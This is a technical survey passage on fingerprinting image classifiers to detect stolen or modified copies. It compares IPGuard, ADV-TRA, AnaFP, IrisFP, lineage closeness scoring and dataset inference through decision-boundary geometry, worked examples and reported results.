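One study compared the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and Android malware (DREBIN). For most pairs of models and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the data point was to the first boundary. On the digits, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to a neural network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and a second network's was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. The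 support vector machine was the exception, with much larger gaps in adversarial directions, probably because it handles multiple classes differently.

These results suggest that fingerprints made from adversarial examples may not separate stolen models from independent ones. The adversarial perturbations in this experiment had a length of 5, which put the inputs far beyond both boundaries, and such inputs would also change the labels of most independent models. However, the evidence comes from two fairly simple tasks. Hwang and colleagues add that the gap between the two models' distances is misleading wherever the models already disagree at the starting point, because the distances are then measured to different boundaries.

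ImageNet classifiers show a similar pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, plotted the region that each of five networks assigned to the correct class around a photograph of an anemone fish. The edges of these regions lined up well. When the researchers altered 100 images to make one network give any wrong label, the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. But when they aimed for a particular wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. The class beyond the boundary thus seems far more specific to a model than the boundary's position, so a fingerprint should record the wrong label, not just that the label changed.

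When Liu and colleagues altered images so that four of five networks would give them a chosen label, the fifth network gave the same label for 11% to 46% of the images. An unrelated model can therefore give an input the same label if the input exploits something that many models share.

### Boundaries that are close but still disagree

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out an apparent puzzle, since models with similar boundaries should make the same decisions. The paper answers it by looking at one altered input at a time. An adversarial example transfers exactly when the original and the altered input lie on different sides of one of the second model's boundaries. Two boundaries can be close overall and still have a particular input between them, so the models can disagree on that input.

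Suppose the owner's decision boundary is a horizontal line in two dimensions, with all cats 2 units above it and all dogs 2 units below it. An independent model has a stepped boundary that runs 0.3 units above the line for half its length and 0.3 units below it for the other half. A fine-tuned copy has a straight boundary 0.05 units below the line.

All three models label every cat and dog correctly. The gap between the owner's boundary and the independent one is 0.3 everywhere, or 15% of the distance from the data to the boundary, which is close to the 20% that Tramèr and colleagues measured between two neural networks. The independent model agrees with the owner's on 92.5% of the strip between the cats and the dogs. The owner then spaces test points evenly along the line, just below it, where their own model outputs "dog".

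| Distance of test points below the owner's boundary | Copy gives the same label | Independent model gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.1, the test separates the models well. At 0.5, every model passes, as with adversarial examples far past the boundary. At 0.01, the copy does worse than the independent model because even a tiny shift has moved its boundary past the test points.

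The measurements of Somepalli and Tramèr are compatible because they capture different things. Tramèr and colleagues record only the first change of label along a line from a data point, and compare the gap between the models' boundaries with the distance from the point to the boundary. Somepalli and colleagues' slice score also includes points deep between the images, where an extra region such as "automobile" can appear, and cases where the models give different wrong labels. The boundaries of independently trained models can be close together compared with their distance from the data and still be far enough apart for a test. The test requires that modifying a copy moves its boundary by less than the gap between independent models.

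### What modification does to a boundary

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, drew the same kind of slices for models derived in different ways. They used four architectures and four datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to 120 breeds of dog. Beside each original model they plotted fine-tuned, pruned, quantized, adversarially trained, transferred and distilled versions, and a model with no connection to it. They report five observations:

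1. Derived models have boundaries similar to the original's, while unrelated models have noticeably different ones.
2. The size of the shift depends on the modification. Adversarial training moves the boundary more than fine-tuning does, and pruning half the weights moves it more than pruning a fifth.
3. A model transferred to a new task has a different set of classes, so its boundaries don't correspond to the original's.
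4. Distilled models are less similar to the original than other derived models are.
5. Some parts of the boundary shift greatly after even a small modification, and other parts appear in the original, the derived and the unrelated models alike.

The first observation is the premise itself, but Tang and colleagues' evidence for it has a gap. Their unrelated models differed from the original in architecture or training settings. They did not describe a pair that shared both and differed only in the random start, which is the kind of pair Somepalli and colleagues found most similar. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that a modified copy tends to stay near the solution it began from, which is plausible for fine-tuning and pruning but less so for distillation, where a new network is trained from scratch. The lineage closeness score they built on these observations missed five of 14 distilled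 models, and their plots of those five showed boundaries that differed substantially from the originals'.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from test images and makes it flatter. Across the networks they measured, the training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. This is compatible with the results of Hwang and colleagues, who measured whether two models have the same weak points, because two boundaries can be equally far from the data on average and still run through different places. A similar average distance is therefore poor evidence that one model was derived from another, since an independent model trained by the same method may have it too, and an adversarially trained copy may not.

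### Choosing the test points

Finding points near the boundary is easy. Paiton and colleagues searched around each of 100 test images for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For a normally trained network, they could continue past 50 directions before the changes to the image became visible. But many of these points are useless for detecting a copied model, either because every competent model has the same boundary there or because the slightest fine-tuning moves it.

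Tang and colleagues discard both kinds by testing. They lightly modify the owner's model and drop any data point where the modified copies no longer match it. Then they train unrelated models and drop any point where those models match the owner's. From the remaining points, they keep the ones that differ most from one another. In their tests, making the extra models took about 2,000 seconds and choosing 100 points took another 800, but an owner only has to do this once.

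As in the cats-and-dogs example, an image must be far enough from the boundary that modified copies keep its label, but close enough that independent models may not. Yang and colleagues derive the lower limit on this distance from how much modification changes a copy's scores, and the upper limit from how confidently independent models keep the original label. They discard images whose lower limit is above the upper one. Points where many classes nearly tie are an extreme case. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these points are highly specific to one model but extremely vulnerable to modification, which is why earlier researchers used them to detect tampering. The *IrisFP* method stays near these points but gives one class a clear lead over the others.

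As with shared mistakes, the control models used for this filtering have to resemble the likely suspect models, including in architecture. If the owner of a ResNet-18 filters the points only against transformers, the remaining points may identify convolutional networks in general, and a rival's independently trained ResNet-18 would match on many of them.

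## Comparing labels at points placed near the boundary

IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, moves images just past the boundary of the owner's model and records their new labels. The tester flags a suspect model if it gives the same labels to a large enough share of these images. Later methods keep this procedure but place the points differently or use control models to choose them.

### How IPGuard makes a fingerprint

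The owner picks a start image, which their model assigns to some class $i$, and a target class $j$. The start can be a training image or random pixels. The target can be a random class or the least likely class, which has the lowest score for the start image. Cao and colleagues tried all four combinations and got the best results from training images with the least likely class. They suspect that the boundary between an image and the class it least resembles is more specific to one model.

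The owner then adjusts the image $x$ to minimise

$$\text{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

where $\text{ReLU}(s)$ equals $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term reaches zero when the target class leads the start class by at least $k$. The second reaches zero when no third class scores higher than the start class. When both are zero, the target class is first and the start class second, so the image lies just across the boundary between those two. The margin $k$ is a lead in logits, and the distance in pixels that produces it varies from image to image.

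Here is an invented search that starts from a cat, with "ship" as the target and $k = 2$.

| Stage | Cat | Dog | Horse | Ship | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| After one step | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Later | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| End | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

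At the start, the first term is $6.0 - (-1.0) + 2 = 9$. The gradient of the sum shows how to change each pixel to lower the cat score and raise the ship score fastest, and one step in that direction reduces the sum to 5.5. In the third row the model already classifies the image as "ship", but the search continues because ship leads cat by only 1.2 and dog now scores higher than cat. The search stops in the last row, where ship leads by exactly 2 and cat is second again.

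IPGuard stops when the sum reaches zero or after 1,000 steps. In the experiments, it never reached the limit, and most points needed only a few steps. The owner repeats the search with other images and classes until there are 100 points. Using 10,000 points instead made almost no difference.

An attack by Carlini and Wagner finds similar points, but it is slow because it looks for the smallest possible change to each image. Making 100 points for an ImageNet classifier took 34 hours with that attack and about two hours with IPGuard. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, IPGuard's changes were about twice as large as the attack's. This matters little for ownership testing, because the altered images don't need to look the same as the originals.

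### Why the margin can be too small or too large

A small $k$ reduces robustness because fine-tuning can easily change the label. Suppose that the ship logit exceeds the cat logit by 0.2, and that fine-tuning lowers the ship logit by 0.15 and raises the cat logit by 0.15. The copy then outputs "cat", and the owner loses a match. A large $k$ reduces uniqueness. The search has to keep adding features that the owner's model uses to recognize ships, and other models trained on the same ship images respond to many of the same features, so they start to output "ship" too.

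Two simpler attacks in the same experiments show both problems. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step and usually lands far past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, even heavily pruned copies matched on at least 74% of its points, but independent models matched on up to 78%. The iterative version takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Independent models matched on at most 3% of its points, but the most heavily pruned copy matched on only 9%.

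To choose $k$, Cao and colleagues needed one number that measured both properties. They rejected the AUC, the chance that a random derived model scores higher than a random independent one. The AUC is 1 whenever all derived models score above all independent ones, even by a tiny margin that may disappear when new models are added. Instead, they calculated the share of derived models flagged and the share of independent models cleared at each threshold from 0 to 1, then averaged the smaller of the two shares over all thresholds.

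As $k$ grew, this score first rose and then fell. Both kinds of model matched more often, but the derived models gained faster at first and the independent models gained faster later. On ImageNet the score had not begun to fall at $k = 200$. An owner therefore can't reuse one dataset's value of $k$ on another, and needs control models to set it.

### IPGuard's results

For CIFAR-10, the owner's model was a ResNet20, a small convolutional network. Cao and colleagues made 15 derived models from it:

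- Four came from fine-tuning, in two cases after resetting the last layer.
- Four came from removing 10% to 40% of the weights and retraining.
- Seven came from removing between 1/16 and 7/16 of the filters in most layers and retraining.

The 80 independent models were 50 other ResNet20 networks with different random starts, 20 networks of two other designs, and ten random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

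The lowest matching rate of a derived model was 0.71 and the highest of an independent model was 0.09, so any threshold between them separates the two groups. Eleven of the 15 derived models matched on all 100 points. Matching fell only when the copier removed many filters, from 0.99 with a quarter removed to 0.71 with 7/16 removed. By then the copy's accuracy had dropped from 91% to 88%.

On CIFAR-100, the lowest rate for a derived model was 0.99 and the highest for an independent model was 0.02. On ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 0.90 and 0.01, but none of the ten independent models had the same architecture as the owner's ResNet50.

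The 50 other ResNet20 networks are the hard cases because their boundaries tend to be similar. Their low match rates are still plausible because IPGuard counts a match only when a network outputs one particular, very unlikely wrong label.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cao and colleagues chose the $k$ that worked best on the same models they report. A more serious limit is that all 15 derived models began from the owner's weights. Cao and colleagues did not test model extraction, citing limited resources, and they name distillation as one way a copier might avoid detection. Distilled and extracted models later proved much harder for IPGuard to detect.

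### Choosing points with the help of other models

IPGuard generates its points using only the owner's model, without checking whether copies keep the recorded labels or whether independent models share them. In 2021, Nils Lukas and colleagues proposed conferrable adversarial examples, which are found by a search that includes this check. Ordinary transferable adversarial examples fool many models, whereas conferrable ones fool the owner's model and those derived from it but not independent models.

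*United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method uses several surrogate models to find examples that carry over to unseen copies. The owner has to train these surrogates first. Yang and colleagues describe the aim as training fingerprints that give consistent outputs on derived models and different outputs on independent ones. Geng and colleagues write that this transferability often leads to false accusations, since an example that carries over to unseen copies may also carry over to unrelated models.

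In 2022, Zirui Peng and colleagues instead computed one universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that moves almost any ordinary image towards the boundary of the owner's model. The pattern reflects the boundary around many images, whereas an IPGuard point reflects it at one place. According to Geng and colleagues, a trained encoder then converts each model's logits into a vector and the tester compares the vectors, so the full method needs scores as well as labels.

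Computing the pattern is slow because it takes several passes over the training data. Yang and colleagues measured almost five hours for a ResNet-18, compared with about a minute for IPGuard. Xu and colleagues point out that all the test images share one pattern, so a copier who learns it can invalidate the whole fingerprint.

### Paths that cross several boundaries

Xu and colleagues replace single points with paths. Their method, ADV-TRA, starts from an ordinary image $x_0$ and moves it towards a target class in steps:

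$$x_{n+1} = x_n - s_n\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_n)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the owner's model becomes more confident in the target class, and $s_n$ is the size of step $n$. The owner adjusts the step sizes so that only the last image gets the target label, shrinking all the steps if the path crosses the boundary too early and enlarging them if it falls short. Each step is about 0.9 times the size of the one before, which places more images close to the boundary. The owner then continues past the boundary with the same step sizes in reverse order, so that the path covers both sides. The last image becomes the start of a new path towards another class, and so on.

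For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each full path crosses ten boundaries with four images per crossing, or 40 images in all. The tester counts the images that the suspect model labels differently from the owner's model. If fewer than half of the path's images are labeled differently, the path counts as a match.

A shifted boundary then changes a smaller share of the labels. If fine-tuning pushes all ten boundaries outwards by one image, ten of the copy's 40 labels change, or 25%, and the path still matches. If the fingerprint contained only the ten images just past the boundaries, all of its labels would change.

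For each owner's model, Xu and colleagues tested 50 derived and 50 independent models. The table gives some of their matching rates on CIFAR-10. For ADV-TRA, the matching rate is the share of matched paths.

| Suspect model | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbation | ADV-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with 20% of weights pruned | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| Copy after adversarial training | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.348 | 0.612 |
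| Independent, same architecture and data | 0.631 | 0.561 | 0.412 | 0.143 |

The three older methods rank an independent model above an adversarially trained copy, so no threshold could flag the copy without also flagging the independent model. ADV-TRA ranks them correctly. Its lowest rate for any type of derived model was 0.612, and its highest for any type of independent model was 0.143.

IPGuard's 0.631 is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 0.09 that Cao and colleagues reported, since both teams used ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10. A different $k$, start image or target class could produce such a gap. Either way, knowing that a test used IPGuard isn't enough to predict how well the method will perform.

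The paths had to cross many boundaries to work well. Paths between only two classes did worse than universal perturbations, while paths through more than six classes distinguished derived models from independent ones almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ImageNet was harder, and ADV-TRA flagged 88% of derived models there at a 1% false-accusation rate. Resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network for 50 rounds cut a copy's matching rate to 0.29, which was still higher than the rates for independent models.

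Extraction weakened the method too. Xu and colleagues measured the method's performance with the F1 score, which is at most 1 and falls with both missed and false matches. On CIFAR-100, the score was 0.90 and 0.93 for two extraction attacks, but only 0.67 for a third, in which the copier had no original data and saw only labels.

ADV-TRA also needs 4,000 queries for a hundred paths of 40 images each, while a typical IPGuard fingerprint needs 100, so part of ADV-TRA's advantage may come from having more data. Xu and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for their method. Yang and colleagues later measured 0.878 on CIFAR-10, and Geng and colleagues, who allowed every method 200 queries, measured 0.799.

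### Calculating how far past the boundary to go

Two March 2026 papers by the same four researchers also address where to place the points. Yang and colleagues replace the trial-and-error choice of $k$ with calculated limits. Their method, AnaFP, starts from training images that the owner's model classifies correctly by a large margin, because independent models are likely to get these right too. For each image $x$, the Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest change $\delta$ that reaches the boundary. The fingerprint point is $x + \tau\delta$, where the stretch factor $\tau$ is greater than 1. With $\tau = 1.5$, for example, the point is 1.5 times as far from the original image as the boundary is.

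They show that $\tau$ should satisfy

$$1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{c\,\lVert\delta\rVert} < \tau < \frac{m}{2L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

The lower limit on $\tau$ keeps the label the same in copies. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that any modification changes any logit at the fingerprint point. In the worst case, a copy's logit for the new label falls by $\epsilon$ and the logit for the original label rises by $\epsilon$, so the new label's lead shrinks by $2\epsilon$. This lead is zero at the boundary and grows at a rate $c$ with distance beyond it, so at the fingerprint point it is about $(\tau - 1)\,c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. Requiring this to exceed $2\epsilon$ gives the lower limit.

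The upper limit on $\tau$ ensures that independent models still predict the original label. Let $m$ be the smallest lead that any independent model gives that label over the others at $x$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which their logits change with distance. Moving the image by $\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$ changes each logit by at most $L\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the remaining lead is at least $m - 2L\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$, which is positive if $\tau$ is below the upper limit.

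Take a boundary at distance $\lVert\delta\rVert = 0.5$, with $c = 8$, $\epsilon = 0.6$, $m = 9$ and $L = 5$. The limits are

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 0.6}{8 \times 0.5} = 1.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9}{2 \times 5 \times 0.5} = 1.8$$

so the point should lie between 0.15 and 0.40 units past the boundary. If the independent models were less sure of the original image and $m$ were 6, the upper limit would fall to 1.2. No value of $\tau$ would satisfy both conditions, and the owner would discard the image.

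In practice $\epsilon$ depends on $\tau$, because $\epsilon$ is a property of the fingerprint point, which moves as $\tau$ changes. Yang and colleagues therefore try 500 values of $\tau$ for each image and keep the one with the most room on both sides.

The derivation uses a straight-line approximation to get the lead beyond the boundary. The lower limit compares the new label only with the original one, so with more than two classes, a third class could still score higher than both. The upper limit is stricter than the test requires, because an independent model that gives some other wrong label doesn't match either.

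The larger difficulty is that $\epsilon$, $m$ and $L$ are defined over all possible derived and independent models. Yang and colleagues estimated them from six control models of each kind. Estimates close to the worst case still left no usable points, so they used less strict percentiles instead.

| Percentile used for $m$ / for $L$ | Usable points | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th / 90th | 0 | none |
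| 20th / 80th | 0 | none |
| 30th / 70th | 11 | 0.848 |
| 50th / 50th | 56 | 0.957 |
| 70th / 30th | 228 | 0.951 |
| 90th / 10th | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The main CIFAR-10 result uses the medians, so up to half of the control models can violate either assumption behind the upper limit. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee uniqueness even for the control models. The formula is better understood as a principled way to rank and filter points, and the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

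For each task, the tests of AnaFP used 120 derived and 120 independent models that had played no part in making the fingerprint. AnaFP had an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on handwritten digits and 0.926 on a collection of protein graphs. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was at least 0.978 for copies made by pruning, fine-tuning or adversarial training, but only 0.756 for distilled models. At one threshold for distilled models, AnaFP flagged 80% of them but also 22% of the independent models. On CIFAR-100, the AUC for distilled models was 0.596, little better than guessing.

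The lower limit helps explain this weakness. A distilled network doesn't start from the owner's weights and learns mostly from ordinary images, so $\epsilon$ can be large at a point beyond the boundary.

### Groups of points where many boundaries meet

Geng and colleagues' method, IrisFP, puts points near places where all the classes almost tie. The owner chooses a target class and alters an image until the model's probabilities are close to $1/C + b$ for that class, where $C$ is the number of classes, and an equal share of the rest for each other class. For ten classes they use $b = 0.2$, which sets the probabilities at 0.30 for the target class and about 0.078 for each of the other nine.

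IrisFP argues that this gives the target class a clear lead without pushing the point deep into that class's region. In the ten-class example, the lead is $\ln(0.30/0.078)$, or about 1.35 logits. IPGuard could produce the same lead by setting $k$ to 1.35, but its point would have only one close competing class, while the IrisFP point has nine.

The owner then makes further small changes to each point to create variants, each with its own random target class. The points form groups of five, and the small differences between images in a group should produce a specific pattern of labels. An unrelated model might match one label by luck but is less likely to match most of the labels in a group.

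Control models decide which groups to keep. Geng and colleagues use nine derived models, made by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, and nine independent ones of three architectures. For each group they compute the average matching rate among the derived models, $\mu_D$, and among the independent ones, $\mu_I$, with standard deviations $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_I$. They keep the groups with the highest values of

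$$\frac{\mu_D - \mu_I}{\sqrt{(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2)/2}}$$

which favours groups with a wide gap between the two kinds of model and little variation within each kind.

Each group also gets its own threshold, an average of $\mu_D$ and $\mu_I$ that gives more weight to the kind with less variation. If the derived models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the independent ones 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is

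$$\frac{0.8/0.1 + 0.3/0.2}{1/0.1 + 1/0.2} \approx 0.63$$

A suspect model counts as matching a group if it matches at least four of the group's five labels. The tester flags the model if it matches enough groups, and a cutoff of 45% to 50% of the groups worked best.

With 40 groups, or 200 queries, IrisFP had AUCs between 0.854 and 0.940 for ResNet-18 networks on five image datasets, and 0.887 for a vision transformer. For one network, the AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, but using 800 added less than 0.008. Adding control models helped more than going beyond 200 queries. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.792 with one control model of each kind and 0.918 with 12 of each.

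Geng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On CIFAR-10, single points near where boundaries meet gave an AUC of 0.691, little better than IPGuard's 0.675 in the same experiments. Filtering the single points raised the AUC to 0.748. Filtered groups with one common threshold reached 0.812, and the full method, which uses separate thresholds, reached 0.893. Most of the improvement over IPGuard therefore came from the groups and the control models rather than the new location of the points.

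The two March papers have opposite weaknesses on CIFAR-100, although both used a ResNet-18. IrisFP had an AUC of 0.927 for distilled models and 0.758 for adversarially trained ones, while AnaFP had 0.596 and 0.930. The two methods were tested on different suspect models, so differences in how those models were trained may explain part of the contrast. In the IrisFP tests, 100 of the 120 independent models had architectures other than ResNet-18, which probably made them easier to recognize as independent.

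### Tamper detection needs the opposite kind of point

Some owners hand their model to a cloud service and want to know whether the service has altered it, for instance by compressing it to save money. They also compare labels at points near the boundary, but they treat any change of label as a sign of tampering. Ideally, the label at each point would change with even the smallest modification to the model, which would make the point useless for recognising a modified copy.

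Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for points where $K$ classes tie exactly. They define a point's sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the model's probabilities before and after a modification. If modifications raise and lower each probability equally often, the expected change is zero, and the sensitivity reduces to

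$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{K} = \log K$$

With natural logarithms this is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten, so points where more classes meet should be more sensitive.

In the experiments, detection improved when more classes tied at a point. One of the hardest changes to detect was a small alteration aimed at individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, a single point detected it 35.7% of the time when two classes tied and 65.2% of the time when all ten did. When enough classes tied, five points detected every modification tested.

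*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) places its points near steep parts of the boundary, where outputs are especially sensitive to tampering. The lower limit in AnaFP favours steep places for ownership tests too, but only if $\epsilon$ stays the same. A larger $c$ means that a point gains its lead over a shorter distance, but this advantage shrinks or disappears if modifications also change the logits more where the boundary is steep. An owner therefore has to measure both $c$ and $\epsilon$ at each point.

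Unusually sensitive queries can also be easier for a model's host to recognise, as Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, show.

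## Measuring how far inputs lie from each model's boundary

A label at a fixed point shows which side of the boundary the point is on, but not how far away the boundary is. If fine-tuning moves the boundary just past an IPGuard point, the owner loses a match, just as if the boundary had moved a long way. Two methods instead start from ordinary images and measure how far each one has to move before its label changes. Tang and colleagues compare these distances between two models, while *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) compares them between two sets of images on a single model.

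### The lineage closeness score

Let $f$ be the owner's model and $g$ the suspect model. For each image $x$, taken from the owner's training set, the tester computes the gradient of the owner's model and keeps only its sign at each pixel:

$$v = \text{sign}(\nabla f(x))$$

Moving a distance $t$ along $v$ makes each pixel brighter or darker by $t$. The tester moves the image along $v$ until each model's label changes. The distances at which the labels change are the boundary distances $d_f$ and $d_g$, defined as in the work of Tramèr and colleagues.

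Both models get the same direction, which comes from the owner's model alone. The image counts as matched if the two models agree on both sides of their boundaries:

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x + d_f v) = g(x + d_g v)$$

Suppose the owner's model changes its label from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 0.03, and the suspect model does the same at 0.05. The image is matched, with a difference of 0.02 between the distances. If the suspect model had switched to "horse", or had labeled the original image "dog", the image would be unmatched. Tang and colleagues also count an image as unmatched if either distance exceeds 1, which is the full range from black to white when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

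If $k$ of $N$ images match, the matching rate is $k/N$. Let $d$ be the average of $|d_f - d_g|$ over the matched images. The lineage closeness score is

$$s = (1 - d) \times \frac{k}{N}$$

A model with 80 of 100 images matched and $d = 0.05$ scores $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. One with 20 matched and $d = 0.20$ scores $0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.16$. Tang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.35, so they would flag the first model and clear the second. Even if the second model's distances were identical to the owner's, its score would be only 0.20, still below the threshold.

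The matching rate usually affects the score much more than the distances do. If both boundaries lie within 0.1 of every image, $d$ cannot exceed 0.1, so the distances can lower the score by at most a tenth. If adversarial training moves a copy's boundary from 0.01 to 0.05 away from every image, the copy loses only 4% of its score, provided that it still has the same classes on both sides. This small loss may be why the score identified all 14 adversarially trained copies in a comparison of 198 pairs of models.

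The same feature makes the score weak when models can easily match by chance. In the earlier two-dimensional example with cats and dogs, the owner's boundary was 2 units from the data, the copy's was shifted by 0.05 and the independent model's by 0.3. If one unit there equals 0.1 on this scale, the average differences are 0.005 and 0.03. With only two classes, an image that stops being a cat can only become a dog, so both models match the owner's on every image. The copy scores 0.995 and the independent model 0.97. Tang and colleagues ran their main tests on 102 kinds of flower and 120 breeds of dog, where a match on the class beyond the boundary is much less likely to be accidental.

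### Filtering the images with control models

Even with many classes, some images match for almost any competent model. Tang and colleagues use control models to remove these images, along with any that stop matching after a small change to the owner's model. A match requires agreement on the classes on both sides of the boundary, so an image that every model labels correctly can still pass the filter if independent models differ from the owner's model on the class across the boundary.

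They then want the 100 of the remaining images that differ most from one another, because varied images have varied gradients and so test more parts of the boundary. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for a large collection, so they add up each image's differences from all the others and keep the 100 with the highest totals. This is fast, but it favours images that are unlike the average, and two of those can still resemble each other.

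An owner who sets the threshold using the independent control models used to filter the images will set it too low. Those models match none of the remaining images, so they score zero by construction, whereas a new independent model will usually score higher. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.35 by scoring four derived and two independent models for each owner's model, and did not reuse those models in their final tests. Two independent models can rule out a badly misplaced threshold but are too few to estimate the rate of false accusations.

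Scores fell as modifications became heavier, as Tang and colleagues intended. They also compared models derived from the same original. These models scored lower with each other than with the original, but still clearly higher than unrelated models did. A high score could therefore mean that the suspect model came from the owner's, that the owner's came from the suspect model, or that both came from a third model, such as a public network. The owner needs other evidence, such as dates, to determine which is true.

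### Access and cost

The tester needs gradients only from the owner's model. The suspect model has to return nothing but labels, so the score works with label-only access. (A suspect model with different classes requires an extra training step first.)

Once the images were ready, scoring a suspect model took about 10 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about one second for IPGuard. Tang and colleagues don't report the number of queries, which depends on how the tester searches along the line. With steps of 0.01, an image whose label changes at 0.05 takes six queries, including one for the original image, and an image whose label never changes takes 101. A hundred images would therefore need between several hundred and about 10,000 queries. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate a change to within 0.01 in about seven queries per image, but it can miss the first change if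 the label changes more than once.

### Distance as a trace of the training data

Dataset inference uses only distances to the suspect model's decision boundary. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training examples. If the suspect model learned from the owner's private images, directly or through the owner's model, those images should lie farther from its boundary than comparable images the owner never used.

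Maini and colleagues first analyze a linear classifier with two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has a part that reveals the class and $D$ coordinates of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Training goes through $m$ examples once, multiplying each by its label and adding the result to the weights. The classifier's score for an input therefore includes the dot product of that input's noise with the noise of every training example. For a new input, these dot products average zero. For a training example, one of them is the dot product of its noise with itself, which averages $D\sigma^2$. If distance from the boundary is measured as the score times the correct label, training examples lie farther away by $D\sigma^2$ on average.

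The effect on a single example is small compared with the random variation. With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 900$, the average gap is $900\sigma^2$, while individual distances vary by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD} \approx 6{,}700\sigma^2$. Someone who guessed from one example whether it was in the training set would be right about 53% of the time. Averaging over $n$ private and $n$ new examples reduces the variation in the gap to $\sigma^2\sqrt{2mD/n}$. With all 50,000 examples, this is about $42\sigma^2$, less than a twentieth of the gap.

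Single distances have the same weakness on real images. *Membership inference* is a standard privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that one boundary distance could not separate training images from others at low false-positive rates, and suggested that the main reason may be differences between the images. An easy image can lie far from the boundary of a model that was not trained on it. Subtracting the average distance of neighbouring images partly corrects for these differences. Dataset inference instead averages distances over many images, since the owner has plenty of training images to test.

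### Two ways to estimate the distances

The first estimate, MinGD, requires the suspect model's gradients. For each other class $t$, the tester looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model output $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = t$$

The tester repeats the search with three measures of the change's size: the total change over all pixels, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, this gives about 30 numbers per image. Maini and colleagues imagine a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, running this version on both parties' models.

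The second estimate, Blind Walk, needs only the model's predicted labels. The tester picks a random direction and moves the image along it in equal steps until the model mislabels it, up to a limit of 50 steps. The tester does this for ten directions from each of three kinds of random noise, which again gives 30 distances.

Blind Walk often worked better, although it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples explain this. Even a training image usually has a few directions in which the boundary is very close, and a gradient search finds those. Random directions better reflect the image's average distance from the boundary, which training probably affects more than the shortest distance.

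### From distances to a verdict of theft

The owner next trains a small network, the confidence regressor, to turn the 30 distances into one score. They estimate these distances on their own model for private training images and for public images outside the training set, then train the regressor to give low scores to the private images and high scores to the public ones. The regressor learns which patterns of distances are typical of training images.

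To test a suspect model, the owner measures distances on that model for equal numbers of private and public images and puts them through the same regressor. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the private images score lower on average. Suppose that ten private images average −0.9 and ten public ones 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The test statistic is

$$\frac{0.7 - (-0.9)}{0.8\sqrt{2/10}} \approx 4.5$$

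which has a p-value of about 0.00015. This is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model treated both kinds of image alike. If the averages were only 0.1 apart, the p-value would be about 0.39. The owner declares the model stolen if the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the test never clears a suspect model.

The table gives Maini and colleagues' results for Blind Walk with ten private images. The gap is the average score of the public images minus the average score of the private images, and most p-values are rounded to powers of ten.

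| Suspect model | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.97 | $10^{-44}$ |
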